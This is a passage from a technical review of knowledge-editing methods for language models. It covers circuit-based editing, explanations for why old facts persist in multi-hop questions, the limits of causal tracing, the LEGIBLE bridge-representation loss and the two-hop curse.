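Averaging the gradient over several points matters because a component's effect may level off. Suppose an edge affects the prediction by min(x, 1), with x = 0 in the corrupted run and x = 2 in the clean run. Its true effect is 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so using that gradient alone gives the edge no importance. At x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the difference of 2 gives 0.8, which is close to the true effect.

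The circuit consists of the K edges with the largest absolute scores. K is 4,000 for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 36 layers), 10,000 for GPT-2 XL and 5,000 for GPT-J.

Averaged over 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, MLPs dominated the scores in layers 0 to 10. Another cluster of MLPs appeared at layers 17 to 22, and both attention and MLPs scored highly at layers 29 to 35. Zhao and colleagues also compared one chain, from the game *Crysis 2* through its developer Crytek to English, with the direct question linking Crytek to English. Components active only in the two-hop circuit were concentrated in the middle and late layers. This fits the idea that an edit located with direct questions misses some of the components used in two-hop recall. But the comparison covers only one example, and some of the extra components may simply recall that Crytek made *Crysis 2*, since the direct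 question skips that step.

They next tested which attention heads matter for the bridge entity and which for the answer. They corrupted the subject, restored the output of one head at a time, and measured how much of the preference for the right word came back. Of 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1% for one of the two targets. Fourteen of these mattered more than twice as much for the bridge entity, nine mattered more than twice as much for the answer, and 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads. In a permutation test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 0.016.

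The difference in depth is probably real, but the groups overlap. The experiment measured the effect on the bridge entity using only the first-hop question, where the bridge entity is the final answer. It therefore shows that some heads used to recall the first fact directly are in earlier layers than heads used to finish the chain. It doesn't show that the model has retrieved the bridge entity by layer 23 when it answers the two-hop question.

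MCircKE freezes every matrix outside the circuit and adds a low-rank change to each matrix inside it,

W_new = W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, r = 32 is the rank and α = 8 sets the scale. Unlike a ROME edit, this update comes from training and spreads over many matrices, including those of attention. In its standard form, the training uses only the direct statement of the new fact. The table gives accuracy on chained questions, averaged over two, three and four hops.

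| Model | ROME | LoRA on the full model | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 31.2% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

MCircKE led CaKE by 15 points in GPT-2 Large but only 3 in GPT-J. Most of the lead in GPT-2 Large came from two-hop questions, where MCircKE scored 67.9% and CaKE 37.0%. On four-hop questions they were nearly equal, at 41.5% and 40.4%. Adding CaKE's practice questions to MCircKE raised four-hop accuracy to 49.3% but lowered two-hop accuracy to 54.1%, and the average fell slightly.

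The results for the other methods don't match earlier work. On version 2 of the counterfactual set, Yao and colleagues report 8.8% for ROME and 63.05% for CaKE in Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 39.0% and 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in prompts, scoring and model version could each contribute. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the setup, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

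An ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large provides stronger evidence for the circuit. These were probably the two-hop cases, since the scores nearly match the two-hop results in the main experiment.

| Parts trained | Direct questions | Chained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.40% | 39.30% |
| All MLPs | 58.85% | 26.00% |
| Random edges, same number | 26.35% | 15.13% |
| Circuit | 73.17% | 67.73% |

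Training all the MLPs works almost as well as training the whole model on direct questions but much worse on chained questions, which suggests that attention has to change too. The number of edges also matters more for chained questions. With 100 to 300 edges, direct accuracy stayed near 62% while four-hop accuracy fell to about 25%. Performance levelled off above 2,000 edges.

It is less certain that the model follows the chain after the edit. In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large answered 67.9% of two-hop questions but only 64.9% of direct questions about the new facts (across all chain lengths). A model that had to recall the new fact and then combine it with another would normally do worse on the two-hop questions. The benchmark allows three tries per question, which may explain some of the difference. But most of its two-hop questions also end in the edited object, so a model that gives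 the new object too readily would answer them correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested for side effects on two general benchmarks, where MCircKE changed scores by 0.10 and 0.24 points, but did not test questions about similar subjects. They also tested only one edit at a time.

Another problem is that MCircKE appears to choose which weights to train using the old version of the question it will later have to answer. To find a circuit, it joins the original facts of a case into a chained prompt. The paper's example asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and *MQuAKE* has a test case with exactly this chain. MCircKE isn't given the new answer to the chain, so this is a smaller leak than training on the test question. But someone editing the capital of Spain wouldn't know whether later questions would reach Spain through Barcelona or Picasso.

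A fairer test would locate the circuit on the Barcelona question and score the edited model on the Picasso question. The random-edge control isn't enough, because any circuit for factual recall would probably beat random edges. Circuits might transfer between questions, since 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large overlapped far more than random sets of the same size. Zhao and colleagues propose reusing circuits this way to save computation, and doing so would also test whether the method depends on knowing the chain in advance.

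## Why the old answer survives an edit

The methods described so far differ in where and how they write a new fact, but they don't explain where the model still finds the old one. For example, a model edited to give Hartford as the capital of Spain still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Barcelona's country. There are three main explanations.

Zhang and colleagues propose that GPT-J stores the fact in more than one place. In their account, the model answers direct questions using shallow MLPs, which the edit changes, and chained questions using deeper ones, which still map Spain to Madrid. If this explanation is right, the old answer should come from MLPs above the edited layers. It should also return whenever the model has to infer "Spain", whichever city or person the question starts from.

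The missed-trigger explanation doesn't require a second copy of the old fact. A rank-one edit responds to one key direction, so the edited matrix can still return Madrid for keys that point in other directions. On this view, the Barcelona question fails because none of its tokens gives the edited layer a key like k\*. If an experimenter supplied k\*, the answer should change to Hartford.

According to the shortcut explanation, the model links Barcelona directly to Madrid, without using Spain, because the two names often appear together in its training text. An edit to a fact about Spain doesn't change that link. If so, the old answer should survive even when an experimenter removes "Spain" from the hidden states, and it should survive most often for pairs that frequently appear together.

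More than one of these explanations can be true. If the edit isn't triggered, the model still has to get "Madrid" from somewhere, possibly a deep copy. A model may also answer some questions hop by hop and others through shortcuts.

### Signs of the old fact in edited models

After ROME edits to GPT-J, He and colleagues found the original answer among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. They conclude that an edit leaves the old fact in place and adds a stronger signal that competes with it. This is plausible because the loss ROME uses to find its value vector falls as the probability of the new answer, Hartford, rises. Raising that probability lowers the probability of other words in general, but nothing in the loss specifically moves the old answer, Madrid, down the ranking. The 46% needs a baseline, though, because a prompt that asks for a capital makes many capitals likely. If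 Lisbon stayed in the top ten as often as Madrid, the figure would be no evidence that the old fact had survived.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to bring the old fact back by training a binary mask that switches off some of the weights in an edited matrix. They trained the mask to make the original object more probable than the new one, with penalties for removing many weights or changing the model's other predictions. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits and applied it to 1,700 others. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the original object in only 0.2% of cases. With 10% of the edited matrix switched off, it preferred the original object for 82% of the unseen edits, and its top prediction matched the unedited model's for 77%.

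The corresponding mask for MEMIT reversed 74% of unseen edits in GPT-2 XL, although it covered only one of the edited layers. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the masks reversed 68% to 79%. The masks were made without using the test subjects, so the original answers very probably came from weights that the edit had left usable. Those weights could be in the rest of the edited matrix or in other layers, and the experiment can't show which.

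Holmov and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was 35 times as large for the new object as for the original one, and attention in the layers above passed on much more of it. The MLPs above the edited layer behaved much as they had for the original facts. Holmov and colleagues infer that these MLPs still process the old fact, and that this is why edits fail to spread to related facts. This agrees with the second-copy explanation, but these experiments used prompts that name the edited subject and included no chained questions.

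The old answer can also return when the question names the subject. In one example, *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) edits Llama 3 8B Instruct to name a different US president. The model gives the new name when asked directly, but gives the original when the prompt also contains the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The paper attributes this partly to later attention layers, which bring information about the old fact to the last token. But the added question contains the old answer, so the model may have copied it from the prompt.

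### Whether tracing shows where to edit

According to the second-copy explanation, a fact is stored in particular layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* gives the main reason for caution about such claims. It took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and compared two measurements for each fact, made at the same layer.

1. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that causal tracing recovers by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, at the token with the largest effect.
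2. The rewrite score measures how far an edit at that layer raises the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise: (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before). A rise from 10% to 91% scores 0.9.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested ROME at nine layers from 1 to 28. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should also be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The paper counts layers from 1, so its layer 6 is probably the layer that He and colleagues call layer 5. Across all layers, the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside the layers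 that MEMIT edits, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Next, they changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, or trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Tracing explained the most on the task with the noisy subject, but it never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance for any combination of task and method. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for another dataset, and for scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

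The 94.7% figure is probably so high largely because ROME works so well. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance was probably between that layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. That can't be the only reason tracing added so little, though. Across all the tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added almost nothing.

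Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that some ways of locating a fact are more useful than others. They argue that causal tracing tends to pick out the parts of a model that turn a fact into output, so an edit guided by it can leave the underlying knowledge in place. They looked instead for the MLPs that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. Using a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to read the sport from the hidden states, and chose the MLPs in layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, and for comparison fine-tuned the same number of weights in parts chosen by tracing.

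Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results. On multiple-choice questions, a format that the editing prompts didn't use, edits to the lookup MLPs produced the new answer at least 40 percentage points more often than the other methods. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers came back after tracing-guided edits, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. After tracing-guided edits, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers. The choice of location therefore mattered when the questions differed from the editing prompts. However, the study edited the models by fine-tuning and didn't test chained questions.

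*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing worked over a much wider range of Dream's layers than tracing suggested. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers with larger average tracing effects generally gave better edits.

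These two studies compare layers using averages over many facts, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also tests whether a single fact's trace shows where to edit it. An average can identify a good region even when single traces are unreliable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. This is one fact with three prompts, but it suggests that a trace depends partly on the wording. Such noise would weaken any correlation between a fact's trace and the success of an edit.

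### Why depth matters more for chained questions

When He and colleagues edited facts with ROME, the choice of layer had little effect on direct questions. On CounterFact, the new object was more probable than the old one for 100% of edited prompts after edits at layers 5 and 10, 97% at layer 15 and 94% at layer 20. But as the edits moved from layer 5 to layer 20, two-hop accuracy fell sharply when the edited fact was the first hop and rose when it was the second.

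A direct question names Spain, so the right key is available at any layer, and ROME optimizes a value that makes the remaining layers output Hartford. ROME probably fails at GPT-J's last layer because no later attention can carry the change from the subject token to the last token.

A chained question also depends on when the edit acts. An edit to the first hop has to act before the second hop uses the new bridge entity, while an edit to the second hop has to act after the model has worked out the existing one. An edit at almost any depth can therefore succeed on direct questions but act too late or too early for a chained one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* measured success only with prompts that name the subject, so its results don't conflict with the effect of depth on two-hop questions.

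### What a successful deep edit shows

IFMET's deeper edit greatly raised accuracy on late facts, but this doesn't show that layers 16 to 20 had held the old fact, because the edit can work without finding it. Gradient descent optimizes a vector to make the model answer Hartford from that point on. A strong enough vector will outweigh "Madrid" whether the old answer comes from the MLPs in those layers, attention, lower layers or a direct link to Barcelona, which IFMET's editing prompt also names.

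*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests an explanation for why ROME works at layers where tracing doesn't find the fact. An edit in one layer may override information the model gathers in earlier or later layers. Many layers could then store a fact, although only some do.

In IFMET's ablations, the same kind of edit didn't help in shallow layers. But at the last token, "Spain" becomes readable only around layers 15 to 17, so a key that reflects Spain is available in the deeper layers and probably not in the shallow ones. The ablation therefore shows where an edit can be triggered, which need not be where the model stored "Madrid". The deep edit made from direct prompts supports this reading. It changed the same deep layers but hardly helped on chained questions, so any second copy in those layers must respond to a different key.

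Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of inference on a different behaviour, truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to random sets of 16 heads worked much less well. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

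Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with a trained change, to find the best edit that each set of heads allowed. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to an edit that could change any head. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective on their own. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads only because the edits were far from the best possible. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than a single fact, and these edits changed attention instead of MLPs, so the result may not carry over exactly to fact editing. The same problem could still affect comparisons of layers there, since a failed edit at one layer may only mean that the method did not find a good edit at that layer.

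### Shortcuts from the question to the answer

Ju, Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024). In their example, a model has learned that the next Olympic Games will be in Asia. If an edit makes France the host country, the model may still answer "Asia" when asked for the continent, because it never uses the country to find the continent.

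They first counted how often the subject of each *MQuAKE* question appears together with the final answer in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the 3,000 pairs appeared together at least once, and some more than 10,000 times. Some of the counts look too high, such as the 25,834 for the soft drink Fanta and Atlanta, where its manufacturer has its headquarters. A search that also matched "Fanta" inside words like "Fantasy" would give numbers like this.

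Next they compared the neurons that matter for a chained question with those that matter for its single facts. The two sets should overlap if the model follows the chain, but the overlap was about 3% for all types of question. When GPT-J answered directly, it was 3.41% for pairs that appeared together at most 10 times and 2.89% for more frequent pairs. With written reasoning, it was 3.61% and 3.46%. These differences fit the shortcut explanation but are small, and with a lower threshold for counting a neuron as important, written reasoning no longer increased the overlap for the rarer pairs.

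Then Ju and colleagues edited the facts and asked the chained questions in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the edited model answered each single-fact question correctly but still gave the old answer to the chained question. After ROME, this happened for at least one wording in 14.57% of cases in GPT-J and 24.14% in LLaMA 2. After MEMIT, the figures were 19.20% and 21.64%. They conclude that shortcuts cause about 20% of failures. But a missed trigger or a second copy would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this count how many failures shortcuts cause.

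The comparison with Wikipedia is better evidence. When the model gave the old answer to all three wordings, the pairs appeared together in Wikipedia more often on average, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But there may again be a simpler cause. Frequent pairs tend to involve famous entities, and a model probably recalls and chains facts about famous entities more reliably, which would make both the old and the new answer more common. After ROME in GPT-J, the new answer appeared in 13.67% of cases with frequent pairs, compared with 8.94% of all cases, and the old answer appeared in 18.80%, compared with 14.57%. Shortcuts alone should raise only the rate of the old answer.

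Finally, they tried to erase the shortcuts. For pairs that appeared together more than 10 times, they found the neurons that mattered for all three wordings of the chained question and set them to zero. The table shows how often the edited models gave each answer to at least one wording.

| Model and editor | Old answer, before erasing | Old answer, after erasing | New answer, before erasing | New answer, after erasing |
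|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.80% | 17.52% | 13.67% | 15.77% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.92% | 22.13% | 12.53% | 14.05% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, ROME | 32.10% | 25.36% | 17.66% | 19.18% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEMIT | 29.34% | 22.12% | 17.46% | 20.13% |

Erasing the neurons made the old answer about a quarter less common in LLaMA 2, with a smaller drop in GPT-J, and made the new answer 1.5 to 2.7 points more common. This doesn't establish that the neurons carried shortcuts. If a deep MLP turns "Spain" into "Madrid", its neurons also matter for the chained question, so setting them to zero would weaken the old answer even without a shortcut. Ju and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons.

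The effect of the edit's position gives a reason to doubt that shortcuts are the main cause. A direct link should preserve the old answer whichever fact in the chain is edited, but in Zhang and colleagues' results for PMET, early edits clearly lowered the rate of old answers while late edits barely did. Edits in the middle of the chain lowered it only from 35.90% to 35.66%. The rate barely changed when the question didn't name the edited subject, as both the missed-trigger and second-copy explanations predict. Shortcuts may account for some of the old answers that remain after early edits.

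### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would sort individual questions, since different questions may fail for different reasons. It could use GPT-J and the edit to Spain's capital, and then repeat the steps for other edits:

1. Collect two-hop questions about Spain's capital that the unedited model answers correctly. Some should start from places or people that often appear in text with Madrid, and others from ones that rarely do.
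2. Suppress "Spain" at the last token in layers 17 to 19 of the unedited model, as Zhang and colleagues did. If "Madrid" stays as probable as before, treat the question as a shortcut.
3. Edit layer 5 with ROME. Keep the questions that still get "Madrid" although the direct question gets "Hartford".
4. Run each remaining question again, but replace the key that enters the edited matrix with k\* at the end of "the country where Barcelona is located".
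5. In a separate run, leave the key alone. Replace the MLP outputs at the last token in layers 17 to 21 with those from the same question about Lyon.

The explanations predict different results:

| Intervention | Second copy | Missed trigger, without a second copy | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Spain" | "Madrid" becomes less likely | "Madrid" becomes less likely | Little change |
| Supply k\* in layer 5 | "Madrid" remains if the deep MLPs outweigh the edit | "Hartford" | "Madrid" remains if the direct link outweighs the edit |
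| Replace deep MLP outputs | Shift towards "Paris" | Little change | Could go either way, since deep MLPs may also hold the shortcut |

If supplying k\* gives "Hartford" and replacing the deep MLP outputs gives "Paris", the edit wasn't triggered and deeper MLPs supplied the old answer.

Steps 4 and 5 both need controls. The vector that the edit adds may be strong enough to produce "Hartford" in reply to any question, so the experimenter should also supply k\* in a question about the currency of Barcelona's country, where the right answer is still the euro. The control for the deep MLPs is to make the same replacement in a direct question about Spain's capital in the unedited model. If that also moves the answer towards "Paris", the deep MLPs take part in direct recall too, and aren't a separate copy used only for chained questions.

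## Writing the new fact in the form the second hop reads

An edited model may store the new fact in a form that the rest of the chain can't use. Zhiyun Shi develops this idea in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a single-author preprint whose results others have yet to replicate.

In Shi's account, fine-tuning a model on "The capital of Spain is Hartford" trains it to output "Hartford" after "The capital of Spain is". But to answer a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, the model's hidden state at the end of "the capital of Spain" has to resemble its state just after reading "Hartford", because it normally looks up facts about Hartford from that kind of state.

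Shi tests this mainly on the same 213 questions about first-hop edits, with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The new object is never the right answer to these questions, so a model can't pass by giving it too readily.

### Finding the reading window

The reading window is the range of layers in which the second hop reads the bridge entity from the end of the phrase that describes it. Shi locates the window's start and end with separate experiments, using injection experiments on first-hop facts for the start. Injecting a state for the right entity at layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B restored much of the second hop, but injecting it at late layers did little.

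The end comes from experiments that cut later tokens' attention to the bridge. Shi places it at the shallowest layer from which the cut leaves at least 90% of the answers correct, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and layer 26 in Qwen3-8B. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but accuracy changes quickly near it. In Qwen3-8B, 81% of the answers stayed correct with a cut from layer 24, and 93% with a cut from layer 26.

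Blocking later tokens from attending to the bridge position, from the early layers onward, removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. The rest may come from shortcuts, lucky guesses, or information that had already moved to other tokens. The window therefore applies to only some of the chains the model answers.

### The bridge after fine-tuning

Shi next compared two hidden states at each layer. One is the state h at the end of the descriptive phrase in the test question. The other is the state e that the unedited model forms at the end of the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Hartford". The distance between them is

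‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

which is 0 when the states are identical.

At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance between the bridge state and the new entity was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, so training on the new fact had moved the state slightly further from the new entity. Shi also counted how often the bridge state lay nearer to the new entity than to the old entity. The share was 23% in the unedited model, and fine-tuning or CaKE raised it only to 37% or 38%. The 23% is a useful baseline because the model had not yet learned the new fact.

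A large distance doesn't prove the state is unusable, because two states can differ in ways the second hop ignores. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence. Giving fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models the right state at the bridge raised their accuracy to 54–55% on questions in cloze form. The same replacement gave 35–45% in Llama-3-8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. In the unedited models it gave 68%, 57% and 58%, which is more than they score on their original chains (51%, 43% and 45%). So even the models' ordinary facts seem to produce bridge states that the second hop reads imperfectly.

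### The LEGIBLE loss

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the bridge towards the state that the second hop can use. For the edit to Spain's capital, it works as follows:

1. Give the unedited model "This is about Hartford" and save the hidden state at the end of "Hartford" in layer t, the last layer of the reading window. Call this state e_t(o\*).
2. Ask the model what role the answer plays in the relation. From its reply, "capital", build descriptions such as "the capital of Spain" and "Spain's capital". There are four for each relation.
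3. Choose three other subjects of the same relation, such as France, that don't appear in the test data.
4. Train the model on the new fact and six paraphrases, with two extra terms in the loss.

The first extra term pulls the state at the end of each description d(s) towards the saved one:

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o\*)‖² / ‖e_t(o\*)‖²,

averaged over the descriptions. The second keeps the descriptions of the other subjects s′ where the unedited model had them. With h⁰ for a state in the unedited model,

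L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h_t(d(s′)) − h⁰_t(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰_t(d(s′))‖².

The full loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the words of the new fact and w is 3. The training is a LoRA update across all layers, as in the fine-tuning baseline, and takes about 11 seconds per edit. It uses no chained questions.

Shi got higher accuracy by training the bridge at a later layer. When Shi trained it at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, near the start of the window, its distance had drifted back up to 0.56 by layer 24, and accuracy on the bridge questions was 57–59%. Training it at layer 24 brought the distance there down to 0.16, and accuracy was 62–71%. Training at layer 24 also changes the layers below it, so the bridge moves towards the new entity from about layer 8 onward.

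The wording of the descriptions matters too. Early versions used phrases such as "the continent where Spain is located", which pulled the state at "located" towards the name of a continent. The model then sometimes wrote "located" as an answer. Shi solved this by using only phrases that end in the subject's name or a noun such as "capital".

LEGIBLE trains the model to reduce this distance, so the 0.16 is not independent evidence for the theory. The number does show that the training carries over from the descriptions to the test questions, about three quarters of which contain none of the training descriptions word for word. The theory has to predict accuracy on the chained questions.

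### Accuracy when the new object is only a bridge

The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions. The first row is the unedited model's accuracy on the same chains with their original facts.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

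LEGIBLE scored about twice as high as fine-tuning and CaKE in all three models. Under stricter scoring, which also counts an answer as wrong if it names the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50%, 45% and 53%, while the unedited models scored 35%, 30% and 37%. On the 182 questions whose answer never appears as a word in the fine-tuning text, LEGIBLE scored 66% in Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuning scored 21%. The result also held on a second benchmark, RippleEdits, and in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where LEGIBLE scored 78% and CaKE scored 42%.

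A newly learned fact works better in a chain than a fact from pretraining. The replacement results suggest why, since a clean copy of the entity's state also worked better than the model's own bridge. Shi tested this further by using LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. The test questions paired each rewritten fact with a relation, and described the bridge in words, that the training hadn't used. On questions whose single facts the model knew, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

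LEGIBLE still damages related facts. It left 66% of the previously correct answers about other subjects unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B, 46% in Llama-3-8B and 62% in Qwen3-8B. These shares are higher than fine-tuning's but far below AlphaEdit's. On 100 development cases in Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 30 other subjects fixed instead of three raised the share from 64% to 80% without lowering accuracy on bridge questions. The damage to related facts can't explain the gain in the table, because the new object is never the right answer there. It could explain some of LEGIBLE's scores of 73% to 94% on second-hop edits, where the new object is always right and plain fine-tuning already does well.

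### Why AlphaEdit does better than fine-tuning here

On these first-hop edits, but not on second-hop ones, AlphaEdit nearly matched the unedited models' accuracy on their own facts, without training on descriptions of the bridge. Shi attributes this to AlphaEdit writing into early MLPs at the subject token, where the model keeps its own facts about the subject. The layers above can then process the new fact much as they would a fact from pretraining, in time for the second hop to read it.

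The measurements at the bridge are consistent with this. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 71% of the questions after AlphaEdit. The average over the whole window was 68%, compared with about half for fine-tuning.

Nothing in the fine-tuning loss favors the early layers, because changing any layer that leads to the word "Hartford" can reduce it, including layers near the output. A change near the output is enough for a direct question but comes after the second hop has read the bridge. This also explains why the fine-tuned models so often answered with the new object itself.

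### Changing the target of the loss

To check that the form of the bridge matters, and not just the extra training, Shi changed only the state that LEGIBLE's loss pulls the bridge towards.

| Target state | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new entity, read in a neutral sentence | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| The new entity, about to be copied from the prompt | 67% | 50% | 49% |
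| The model's state with the new fact in its prompt | 25% | 32% | 25% |

Three more targets did no better than fine-tuning. The new object's output embedding, the direction that makes the model produce its name, gave 22–23%. The object's input embedding, the vector for its name before the first layer, gave 25–27%. The state for an unrelated entity gave 15–23%.

Shi's theory predicts the low score for the output embedding, since that vector leads directly to the word. The second row shows that a state can do both jobs. When the prompt has already given the name and invites the model to repeat it, the model has read "Hartford" and is also about to say it. Learn the Inference pulls an edited model towards the state produced by a prompt that contains the new fact. The result for that kind of prompt may help to explain why the method did not make the right answer to chained questions more probable.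 The comparison is loose, because the method works at the subject with a rank-one edit.

For each method, Shi also measured how often the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one, averaged over the layers of the reading window, and compared this with accuracy on the 213 questions. The correlation was 0.95 over 18 methods in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.84 and 0.89 over 14 methods in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The methods appear to include versions of LEGIBLE with different weights and targets, so they are not all independent cases. The comparison between AlphaEdit and a weak version of LEGIBLE (w = 0.1) is more informative because they work very differently but scored similarly on both the bridge measure (68% and 67%) and accuracy (53% and 51%).

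The pattern also appears within a single model's answers. Models edited with methods that don't train the bridge towards the new entity correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions whose bridge read as the new entity in most of the window, and 14% to 24% of the others. Famous entities could explain part of this gap, because they may be easier both to represent and to answer questions about. Replacing the bridge's state gives stronger evidence because it changes nothing else. In models trained with LEGIBLE, putting the old entity's state back into the bridge lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

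### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans gave this failure its common name, the two-hop curse. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they fine-tuned models on 693 invented chains of facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The training included the single facts from every chain, but it included two-hop questions for only 450 of them, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models recalled the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers to the two-hop questions were no better than chance.

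The researchers also tested whether the order of storage explains the failure. If a model stored each fact at a random depth, the first fact would lie below the second in about half of the chains, so order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. They then enforced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed at chance. Putting facts at suitable depths is therefore not enough when both are new, which also matters for methods that edit deeper layers.

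They suggest instead that the bridge entity has two roles. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns a state that produces "Hay" as output. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from "Hay" as input. A two-hop question needs one state to serve as both output and input, but nothing in the training makes the two states match. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" as text and then reads it as input.

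Balesni and colleagues tried to encourage the first hop with an extra loss at layer 10, using either the output or the input embedding of the bridge entity as the target. Neither helped, but this wasn't a good test of their hypothesis, because the models learned to produce the bridge only for the training chains.

When the second fact came from pretraining, Llama-3-8B answered about 20% of the two-hop questions and about 65% of the direct questions about that fact. Shi reused this benchmark with 1,380 questions. In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning scored 17%, the better of the two embedding losses 22%, and LEGIBLE 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 11%, 20%, 41% and 66%. These results support the idea of two roles but make it more specific. Because the input embedding failed as a target, the second hop apparently needs the model's representation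 of the entity after several layers, rather than the embedding of the word.

### Matching representations in models trained from scratch

Small models trained on invented data allow a more controlled test of the two-role hypothesis. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained GPT-2-style models on facts of the form (a, r₁) → b and (b, r₂) → c, then asked for c given a, r₁ and r₂. They replaced the input b in the second fact with the hidden state the model had when it was about to output b. The model couldn't find c, so this model represented b differently as an output and as an input.

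To remedy this, they added training examples that map b to itself, which they call an identity bridge. With these examples, all the models they tried could answer some two-hop questions of a kind absent from the training data. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the simplest data, where each subject had one first-hop relation, and fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine.

Lin and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer network that adds up the vectors of its input tokens, that training with the identity examples leads to right answers and training without them leads to wrong ones. The proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to find weight matrices of low rank. The identity example gives b's score pattern a peak at b, and the second fact gives it a peak at c. The pattern for a must also peak at b, and the lowest-rank way to achieve this is to copy b's whole pattern, including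 the peak at c.

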